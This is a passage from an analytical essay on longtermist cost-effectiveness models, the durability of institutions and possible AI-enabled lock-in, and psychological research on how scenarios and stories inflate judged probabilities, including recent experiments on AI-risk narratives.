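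A charity with $1 million could spend it on public health in poor countries and save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. It could instead fund research on pandemics that might end civilisation. Tarsney counts only the research's benefits that come more than a thousand years from now. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for those thousand years, its chance of surviving them would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so the grant would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10^−14.

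After that, events that cancel the grant's effect occur at a constant yearly rate, r. Some of them destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save. Others would have replaced it anyway. If humans had died out, for example, another intelligent species might eventually have evolved on Earth, and from then on it would matter much less that humans had survived. In the model, it stops mattering altogether. The chance that no cancelling event has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so the expected value of the grant is

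p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and V(t) is how much better the world is in year t with a civilisation than without one.

The result depends heavily on how V grows. In one version of the model, people stay on Earth and civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year, about as much as today. Multiplying this by p gives 0.00012 years of healthy life per year, so the pandemic grant would need about 83 million years to match the health grant. It is the better choice only if r is below 0.000000012.

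In the other version, people start settling other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The settled region is a sphere, so the number of stars in it grows with the cube of time, from about 90 after 1,000 years to 90,000 after 10,000. Each star supports 300 million people on average. Over much of the range, the value of the grant is proportional to 1/r⁴, so cutting the risk by a factor of ten makes the grant ten thousand times as valuable. The grant is the better option if r is below 0.000135, or about one in 7,400 a year.

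The table gives the value of the pandemic grant as a multiple of the health grant.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

Tarsney considers one in 7,400 a fairly high rate for the distant future, so the version with space settlement favours longtermism but doesn't settle the matter. The version without it looks bad for longtermism, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may push r above the limit. But that result depends on the pessimistic figures. If $1 million reduced the risk of catastrophe by one in ten billion, and Earth eventually supported a hundred times as much well-being as today, the pandemic grant would be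 the better choice at any rate below 0.006 a year.

Even where the pandemic grant is the better option, its benefits may not extend into the most distant future. At a rate of one in 100,000, 99% of its value comes within about a million years. Tarsney therefore suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

Nobody knows the true value of r, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism, just as the small chance of lock-in strengthened the case for the institution. Suppose a planner thinks space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and, if it does, that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. The chance of both is one in a million, but in that case the pandemic grant would be worth 47 million times as much as the health grant. The pandemic grant's expected value is therefore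 at least 47 times the health grant's, and almost all of it comes from a future that the planner considers extremely unlikely.

### Resting a decision on tiny probabilities

Tarsney is uneasy about this. He also considers a future in which people surround stars with computers that run about 10^25 happy simulated minds per star. If the planner gives this future a one-in-a-million chance as well, the pandemic grant becomes at least 150 billion times as valuable as the health grant. A reviewer suggested that the probability of such scenarios might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits that the evidence does not clearly rule it out. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^994, and no observation available today could show which is more accurate.

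The largest scenario also dominates Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of future population. A 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 people to the expected total, so the probabilities of smaller futures hardly matter. This reasoning gives the most weight to the largest scenario anyone can describe, however weak the evidence for it. A critic could also describe an equally vast harm that the same action might cause, and nobody could show that it was less likely.

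Still, it would be a mistake to ignore every small probability. A safety inspector at a nuclear plant is very unlikely to prevent a meltdown on any given day, but the job is clearly worth doing. The longtermist calculation is weak more because its probabilities are guesses than because they are small. Engineers can estimate the inspector's chance of preventing a meltdown from the failure records of pumps and valves, but nobody has records of how often civilisations fail after settling other stars.

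Tarsney proposes a rough test, which is to ignore the best and worst outcomes up to some total probability and see whether the decision changes. On pessimistic figures, ignoring outcomes with a total probability of about 10^−18 could be enough to make the health grant better. On more generous figures, a planner might have to ignore 10^−8 or more. The institution in the simple example does much better, because a planner would have to ignore a 5% chance. That figure is also a guess, but people routinely consider probabilities of that size.

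### Cluelessness

Even a lasting effect gives no reason to act unless someone can tell whether it is good. Philosophers call being unable to tell "cluelessness". In an example by James Lenman, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Almost anything people do changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so even trivial choices can have enormous consequences that nobody can foresee.

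A common reply is that such consequences cancel out in expectation. As far as the bandit could know, killing the woman was as likely to lead to a tyrant as sparing her. Hilary Greaves accepts this reply when there is no reason to expect one outcome more than the other. But she argues that many important decisions involve specific reasons on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh. If one AI company slows down, for example, researchers may have more time to make its systems safe, but a less careful rival may take the lead.

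Suppose a policy to slow AI would make the far future better by 10 units if it works and worse by 10 if it backfires. The evidence suggests only that its chance of working is between 40% and 60%, so its expected value is between −2 and +2. If the policy also brings a guaranteed benefit of 0.1 today, the range becomes −1.9 to +2.1. The planner still can't determine whether to adopt it, because small, well-understood benefits are not enough to decide the matter when the range of possible long-run effects is this wide.

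Tarsney raises a related worry, that civilisation may survive for millions of years but drift between good and bad conditions, so that survival is worth little on average. He replies that it would be an odd coincidence if the good and the bad balanced almost exactly. This is a reason to doubt that the long-run value is zero, but it doesn't rebut the objection that nobody knows whether the value is positive or negative. Tarsney assumes throughout that people can assign precise probabilities, and accepts that longtermism may be harder to defend without that assumption.

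Greaves and MacAskill reply that someone who does not know how to improve the far future can pay for research on the question or save the money until people know more. This works well if there is plenty of time, but helps much less if a technological break is close.

Another reply is to concentrate on preventing extinction, where the better outcome seems clearer. William MacAskill questions this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation within the hundreds of millions of years that Earth has left. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that the region stayed empty. Preventing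 extinction would then be worth about a quarter of what it first appears to be, provided the replacements would be as good as humanity.

An AI that took over from humans would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the far future must therefore believe that a human civilisation would be better than an AI one. MacAskill argues that people who make that judgement have no good reason to refuse similar judgements about different human futures. This is a fair charge of inconsistency, but a sceptic could also answer it by saying that we can't tell which future would be better in either case.

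### Could AI make institutions permanent?

Tarsney expects reforms of institutions or values to fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or might have made it anyway. The historical record supports him. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted about 19 years. If half of them fail within that time, the yearly risk of failure is about 3.6%. A constitution would need a yearly risk of about 0.007%, some 500 times lower, to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years.

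MacAskill answers that AI could remove the reasons institutions have changed. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and officials gradually reinterpret the rules. A government could give an advanced AI system the goal of enforcing its constitution and put the system in charge of robotic police and soldiers. The government could store copies in many places and regularly reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from that goal. The rulers might live indefinitely, perhaps as digital copies. They might also design most new minds and choose their values so that nobody wanted to rebel. Moral progress could end even without a dictator if each generation designed the next to share its opinions.

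*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, adds that the first division of territory in space could last indefinitely, because stars are so far apart that settlers might be able to defend theirs against a much stronger attacker. The paper rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could turn out to be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. These are personal judgements, and he is not confident that the events behind them will happen.

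Stored copies would protect a constitution from only some kinds of decay. An exact copy of the original AI would still have to apply old rules to situations that its makers never imagined. Interpreting them loosely would change the constitution in practice, while interpreting them rigidly might stop the rules from working. The government would also need either complete dominance or a lasting balance of power with its rivals, and one successful attack could end the arrangement. These are good reasons to doubt that lock-in is likely but weaker reasons to ignore it, since a 5% chance was enough to dominate the result in the simple example.

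Lock-in would also make short-lived arrangements more important. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a dictator who secures power for only 10 years, uses that time to gain another 20, and by then has AI that makes the regime permanent. A good institution could also become permanent if it survives until the break. If its risk of ending is 1% a year, it has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, a 37% chance of lasting 100, and a 5% chance of lasting 300. Ordinary reforms are therefore much more likely to influence a break that comes soon than one centuries away.

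### Is survival enough?

Bostrom has proposed that people who want to do the most good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule makes sense if nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless. He has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time, which would leave few futures in between.

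*Beyond Existential Risk* gives two main reasons to expect futures of intermediate value. A permanent dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or groups with different values might divide up the available resources, with only some of them using their share well. In the paper's example, terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Bostrom's rule still favours the government because it lowers the risk of extinction.

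The example shows that the rule can go wrong, but it assumes that people know how the government would affect the future. Finding a reliable way to improve the future is harder than showing that its quality matters. If the effect could be anything from 5% worse to 5% better, for instance, the value with the government is between 95 and 105, which could be higher or lower than 99.

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends both delaying lock-in and improving what gets locked in. Governments could delay it by slowing the development of AI, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, or writing treaties that expire unless the parties renew them. They could improve the outcome by spreading control of AI among several countries and companies, and by encouraging people to debate moral questions before anything becomes permanent. Delay is easier to defend because it requires less confidence about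 which values are right, but it still favors whoever gains power in the meantime.

### Patient and urgent strategies

If the world stays familiar for centuries, there is a strong case for investing money now and spending it later. In an example that appears alongside Thornley's *Summary* of Tarsney's paper, $1 growing at 5% a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years. If the world economy grows at 2% a year, the investment's share of it rises about 330-fold. The people who eventually spend the money will probably also know more about how to use it.

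But the fund has to survive, and its trustees have to stay faithful to its purpose. A 1% chance each year of losing the whole fund cuts its expected value after 200 years from $17,000 to about $2,300. A 5% chance cuts it to 61 cents, less than the original dollar. Patient savers therefore depend on courts, property rights and honest trustees, and may do as much good by strengthening those as by saving.

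The case for saving is weaker if a technological break comes soon. A dollar invested at 5% only doubles in 15 years, and by then the most important decisions may already have been made. What planners should do instead depends on whether the break erases or preserves existing arrangements.

| Expected future | What is likely to last | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar world for centuries | Knowledge, invested funds, and institutions that each generation chooses to keep | Saving, research and institution-building |
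| A near break that erases existing arrangements | Little apart from survival | Preventing catastrophe and helping people now |
| A near break that locks arrangements in | The rules, values and balance of power at the time | Early work on AI and its governance |

In the last case, *Beyond Existential Risk* predicts that several decisions will matter for a very long time, including what goals developers give the first AI systems to match human abilities, what legal status digital minds receive, and whether the most powerful countries stay democratic. People would have to make these decisions quickly, while they still know little about the consequences, and any mistakes could also last a very long time. This is a strong argument for rules that people can correct. If the city's law on automated police expires every ten years unless the council renews it, the council can fix its mistakes in 2040,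 as long as the police still obey it.

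## Why do some futures seem more likely than they are?

Most of the probabilities in long-range planning are guesses, including the 5% chance of lock-in that determined how long a new institution's benefits could be expected to last. Psychologists have found that such guesses depend on how a future is described as well as on the evidence for it. An outcome described with a cause and concrete details often seems more likely than the same outcome described without them, although adding details can never make it more probable.

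Two events together are never more probable than either one alone, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the second factor is at most 1. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8^10, or about 11%. But a reader who finds every step convincing can easily conclude that the scenario will probably come true.

### Details that make a future convincing

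*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes the best-known experiment, in which 142 students at the University of British Columbia read about Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They had to say whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody got the order right.

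Professional forecasters made the same kind of error about world events. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric means of their estimates, which limit the influence of a few very high answers, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Each person saw only one question, so the first group had no reason to assume its question meant a suspension without an invasion.

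The experiment does not show which group was wrong. An invasion of Poland may have been a good reason to expect a break in relations, and the first group may not have thought of it. In that case, 0.14% was too low and 0.47% may have been about right. Either way, the two estimates were inconsistent, and adding one clause made the second more than three times as high as the first.

The effect was smaller when the added cause was obvious. On average, people estimated the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the fall in consumption had already made people think of higher prices. The causes that add the most conviction are therefore plausible ones that readers had not considered, which scenario writers are always looking for. Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy*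 suggests that readers ask how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

Telling one story about how something happens can also make people forget the other ways it could happen. If ten independent accidents could each close a port for good, and each has a 5% chance of happening this century, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, even though none of the ten would make a convincing story alone. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios therefore favour a plan's success over its failure, because success takes one sequence of likely steps, while failure can come about in many unlikely ways.

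The conjunction fallacy depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the error, and that dropped to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathizes with that approach but much less with the attempt to discredit the original findings. In 2001, Gigerenzer's colleague Ralph Hertwig tested the question with Kahneman, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and some frequency versions still produced errors.

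Small payments and discussion also reduce the error. In experiments that Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin published in 2010, 58% of people working alone got the Linda problem wrong. That fell to 33% when a correct answer earned a small payment, and to about 10% when people could also discuss the problem in groups of three.

People reading about the twenty-second century usually have none of these aids. They tend to see one scenario at a time, as the Istanbul forecasters did, without the outcome stated on its own beside it. Planners can make the comparison themselves by asking how many of 100 possible futures contain the outcome, and then how many of those reach it in the way the scenario describes. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke errors, so their percentages do not measure how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life.

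### Imagining a future raises its odds

Imagining a future can also make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to expect a major bowl invitation, but the two groups' predictions of the season's record did not differ. Having to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference in either experiment. Carroll concluded that people judge an event more likely when they can picture it more easily.

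Derek Koehler's review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposes a different mechanism. To explain or imagine an event, people temporarily assume that it happens and ask how well that fits what they know. The assumption changes which evidence they look for and how they weigh it, so they give other possibilities less attention even afterward. If Koehler is right, the person most likely to overestimate a scenario's likelihood is its author, who may have spent months assuming it is true.

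In a much more recent paper, Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently shown that explaining an event raises confidence in it. Imagining an event can also affect behaviour. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, 47% of homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with 20% of those who had only heard about its advantages.

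But trying to imagine something can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the vague symptoms rated their chance of catching the disease lower than students who had only read about them did. Readers who try and fail to picture a future with no familiar people or places may likewise take their failure as a sign that it won't happen.

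### Dividing a future into parts

Amos Tversky and Koehler proposed a theory in 1994 that explains another way in which judged probabilities grow. According to their support theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, or support. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

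where s is the support for each description. Replacing "a natural cause of death" with "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" does not change what could happen, but it reminds people of possibilities and so increases the support.

In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the chances of different causes of death for a person chosen at random from all those who die in the United States each year. Some students judged broad categories, and others judged the parts of those categories.

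| Cause of death | Judged as one category | Sum of its parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Accident, homicide or other unnatural cause | 32% | 53% | 8% |

The estimates for the separate causes of death add up to 126%. Listing the causes separately brought the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth but moved the estimate for unnatural causes further from it. A long list of ways AI could transform society may therefore correct an underestimate or inflate an overestimate, and the increase alone does not show which.

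Listing unusual examples can have the opposite effect and make a category seem less probable. In a 2004 study by Steven Sloman and colleagues, people judged death from disease less likely when the question mentioned pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis before "any other disease". A writer who illustrates a broad possibility with far-fetched examples can make readers underestimate how likely it is.

People give too little weight to possibilities that nobody lists. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. On average, people assigned 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of its branches, including faults in the ignition and starting systems. The "other" category now included those faults and should have received 47%, but it got only 14%. A planner who spreads probability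 over four written scenarios is likely to leave too little for all the futures that nobody wrote down.

### Experts who worked through scenarios

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios improve experts' judgement. Econlib (2006) quotes his description of a consulting industry that tries to cure overconfidence by having clients imagine many futures and write full stories of how each could come about. His earlier results had divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and more accurate "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Tetlock thought scenario exercises might help by making hedgehogs think more like foxes.

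According to LeCompte's summary of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and the effect was stronger for experts than for people outside their field. It was also stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. More detail strengthened the effect, and the probabilities assigned to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. Foxes were more susceptible than hedgehogs, probably because they were more willing to take an unfamiliar story seriously.

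Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% does not restore the original estimates. Suppose an expert gives four possible futures probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, then raises them to 45%, 40%, 35% and 30% after working through a story about each one. The total is now 150%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 30%, 27%, 23% and 20%, so the probability of the least likely future has doubled although the expert has learned no new facts. When Tetlock pointed out such inconsistencies, hedgehogs mostly returned to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards those they had made during the exercise.

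LeCompte reports limited evidence that the exercises also made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes. This is a good reason to write down probabilities before reading the scenarios, but not enough to condemn scenarios, since many planners use them to find weaknesses in a plan rather than to estimate odds. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman offered another remedy in 1995, when they found that people who had explained one outcome became less biased if they also explained a plausible alternative.

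### Good stories and fictional evidence

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued that films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, so people should expect to overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good entertainment. He called this good-story bias. Many films show human heroes defeating an invasion, but hardly any end with everyone suddenly dying without warning, because few people would enjoy that. Bostrom thought that correcting for the bias would lead people to assign more probability to undramatic ways for humanity to end, and might raise their estimate of the total risk.

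LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* credits Bostrom with the term but describes a different error. Bostrom's concern is readers who misjudge how likely a future is because they know similar ones from fiction. LessWrong's is forecasters who please an audience by making their predictions sound like good stories, although nature has no such aim. These forecasters could mislead even a reader who never watches films.

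Knowing that a story is fictional does little to stop it from shaping forecasts, as Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in his 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. People discussing AI often bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They know that neither happened, but they still start from the film and ask how reality might differ. The scriptwriters did not choose killer robots by surveying how AI might behave, so there is no reason to start there. A planner who begins by asking whether machines will rebel has already left out futures in which that question does not arise.

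A 2003 study by Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger provides only indirect evidence that fiction distorts people's expectations of the future. Participants read short stories that contained some factual errors and later repeated those errors when answering general-knowledge questions. The evidence is indirect because the errors were presented as background facts about the real world, unlike the events in a film about 2150.

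If writers choose futures for entertainment, regardless of how likely they are, a story is no evidence for or against the future it depicts, so it gives no reason to think that dramatic predictions are usually false. Suppose careful research supports a 10% chance of some disaster, and a film makes it feel like 30%. The right correction is back to 10%, not down to 3% because the disaster would make a good film.

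How exciting a prediction is matters when a reader knows only that the prediction is famous. Suppose that out of 1,000 predictions, 100 have good evidence, 100 are exciting, and 10 of these are both. If newspapers print every prediction that is exciting or has good evidence, they print 190. All 90 of the dull ones have good evidence, but only 10 of the 100 exciting ones do. Readers should therefore be less impressed by an exciting prediction in the newspaper than by a dull one. But 10% of all 1,000 predictions also have good evidence, so an exciting prediction is as likely to have good evidence as one chosen at random. Once someone has examined the evidence itself, how exciting the prediction is no longer matters.

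### How people picture distant events

An event's distance may distort people's judgement even without a story. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely or that are distant in time, space or social relation. In experiments that Robin Hanson quotes in posts collected as *Our Thinking*, people sorted objects into fewer, broader groups when they thought about a more distant event. Students were also more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when the experiment was further in the future.

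Hanson argues that this makes people overconfident about distant futures, and that they rely too much on trends and simple theories and expect a few large events to affect everyone in the same way. He thinks people tend to imagine history as leading to a global conflict with a hostile, united enemy, and to overlook "trillions of quirky future creatures" with varied local cultures and ordinary pleasures. He adds that this view of the future may still be true even if people are biased towards it.

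The basic effect has held up, but it is modest. In 2015 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues combined more than 200 experiments and found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction, although such an average can be too high if journals prefer positive results. Amy Sánchez, Charlotte Coleman and Alison Ledgerwood tested the effect in 2021 with a large sample and an analysis plan registered in advance. People who thought about a day one year away preferred more abstract descriptions of actions than people who thought about tomorrow, by 0.28 standard deviations. This means that a random person from the first group would prefer more abstract descriptions than a random person from the second about 58% of the time.

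Hanson's argument extends this result from a year to centuries, and from descriptions of everyday actions to beliefs about civilisation. It is a reasonable hypothesis about why so many visions of the far future contain one government, one enemy and one decisive event, but it is too weak to justify changing anyone's estimate of how likely those visions are.

### Which way does the bias run?

The strongest argument that stories favour sudden technological change is that it gives a plot the turning point it needs. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* adds that people also have a personal motive to expect such change, since they want to live in interesting times and see the results of their work. It compares the 2011 film *Contagion* with the COVID-19 pandemic. The film's virus kills 25 to 30% of the people it infects, in every age group and often within 48 hours. The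 real virus killed between 0.005% and 1% of infected people under 70, and usually took at least two weeks to do so. The essay recommends more scepticism about any prediction that would make a good film, would mean living in interesting times, and is due to come true within three or four decades.

The comparison is a fair warning about pandemic films, but it rests on one film and one pandemic. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, so most films would look mild compared with the fourteenth century. Someone applying the three-part test in 1935 would also have been more doubtful about a second world war and a bomb that could destroy a city. Tetlock's results are better evidence that some futures seem more likely than they are. His experts overestimated the chance of change even without a scenario exercise, and doing one raised their estimates most for scenarios of change.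 But most of his questions concerned political events only a few years away, which leaves little time for a status quo to break down.

Those who think stories favour continuity can reply that a plot needs characters readers can recognise, as well as a turning point. The crew of *Star Trek* has computers that can hold a conversation and diagnose a patient, yet people still command the ship. The science fiction essay itself uses this example, and suggests that viewers would not enjoy watching humans lounge about while machines did everything. Frank Herbert's *Dune* is set more than ten thousand years from now, long after a holy war against thinking machines, and its characters are dukes and emperors. Vinge, who predicted a technological singularity, wrote that science fiction authors increasingly felt they faced an opaque wall across the future. For his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he invented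 regions of the galaxy where superhuman intelligence is physically impossible, which left room for human characters.

These arguments are compatible, because stories favour some versions of continuity and some versions of a break. Among familiar futures, starships with human captains make good fiction, but hardly anyone writes novels about a long plateau with a slowly shrinking population. Among the breaks, robot wars are popular, but writers neglect sudden extinction and changes so complete that no recognisable person is left to describe them. Good-story bias therefore gives little reason to think continuity more likely than a break. It is a better reason to move some probability within each group, from the versions with heroes to the versions without them.

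### The case for thinking in stories

Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett argue in *Conviction Narrative Theory* that people need stories because many decisions come without usable probabilities. Suppose a burglar has a 20% chance of being caught and losing 8, and an 80% chance of getting away and gaining 3. Under standard decision theory, the burglar should go ahead, because the expected value is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = 0.8. But a real burglar can't find out the right numbers. Conviction narrative theory holds that people first find a story that seems to explain their situation, then use it to imagine what each choice would lead to, and choose according to how they feel about the results. Stories also help people persuade others and stay committed for years.

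Members of a council choosing a site for a port might explain the same cargo figures with different stories. One might say that their trading city has always outgrown its docks, and another that automation is about to bypass it. The council would build a different port depending on which story it accepted, but without such a story it might never agree to start building.

This is a plausible description of how people reach decisions, and it explains why a spreadsheet seldom moves anyone to act. But it does not show that a story that feels right is accurate. Conviction can keep a council working on a good port through a recession, but it can also keep a council working on a bad port long after the cargo has gone elsewhere. The lack of exact probabilities does not excuse the conjunction fallacy either. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule also holds in systems that replace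 a single probability with a range or with degrees of belief. Someone who has no idea how likely an invasion is can still be sure that a suspension with an invasion is no more likely than a suspension with or without one.

Another defence is that details expose contradictions. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software, called ems, before anyone builds comparable AI by other means. He uses ordinary economics, physics and sociology to work out what would follow. If anyone can copy a skilled em, competition drives its wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware it runs on. A writer who wanted ems to be plentiful and well paid would have to explain what stops people from making more copies, a problem that a vaguer story could hide.

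Other details come from physics. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel from London to New York and back. To an em that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, the delay would feel like nearly 40 seconds. Fast ems who worked together would need to be near each other, so Hanson expects them to crowd into a few very dense cities.

Details that follow from a scenario's assumptions barely lower its probability. If A guarantees B, a story with both is as likely as a story with A alone. Decorative details, such as the name of the first em city, reduce the probability without adding anything useful. Most of Hanson's conclusions are somewhere in between, because economists and sociologists can be wrong about a society that has never existed.

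A scenario can also be useful when parts of it are wrong. If a book draws ten independent conclusions, each with an 80% chance of being right, there is only an 11% chance that all ten are right, but an 88% chance that at least seven are. This defence fails if each conclusion depends on the one before, because an early mistake can then invalidate all the later ones. Hanson didn't claim that his whole story would come true, but he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures that met his main assumptions, and in at least 5% of all futures.

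Since 2016, companies have built highly capable AI without scanning anyone's brain, so Hanson's central assumption, that brain emulation would come first, now looks unlikely. His conclusions about how ems would live and love depend on their having human minds, so they are unlikely too. His argument about wages assumes only that workers are cheap to copy, so it applies equally well to AI.

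## What have detailed AI scenarios done to beliefs and decisions?

Some people who write about AI hope that a concrete story will move readers who ignored the abstract argument. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly with texts much shorter than a full scenario.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in many professions, from software engineering to nursing, with each group given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no timeline. According to the paper's abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three texts together raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Earlier dates generally had no more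 effect than later ones.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the group given the most distant date, 2060, became significantly more worried about losing their jobs, perhaps because that date was easier to believe. With about 610 people in each group, an experiment like this can usually detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, so it rules out large effects but not small ones.

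In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. Across three experiments in the United States and Britain, 10,800 people saw either no headlines or five news headlines with opening lines on one of three topics: catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but people remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction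 for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

A longer, more personal appeal may change beliefs more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised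 them.

The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in a room with the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would fall from 6.4 points to 4.4. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with that title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

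### Stories about one's own life

In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants helped write the story. They told a program about their circumstances, and a language model used their answers to write an opening scene and plan how the event might affect them. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the model suggested a few words, which they could accept or ignore.

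In the first experiment (1,007 people), some participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut funds for training. In the second (894 people), some imagined a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted payments and navigation. Neither topic was AI. Other participants read a ready-made story on the same topic, or used the program to write about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The table gives the effect of co-writing in standard deviations.

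| Outcome | Compared with a ready-made story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk feels | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: how close the risk feels | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

With an effect size of 0.67, a random person who wrote about the satellite attack has about a 68% chance of supporting protection more strongly than a random person who wrote about something unrelated. With an effect size of 0.10, the chance is 53%.

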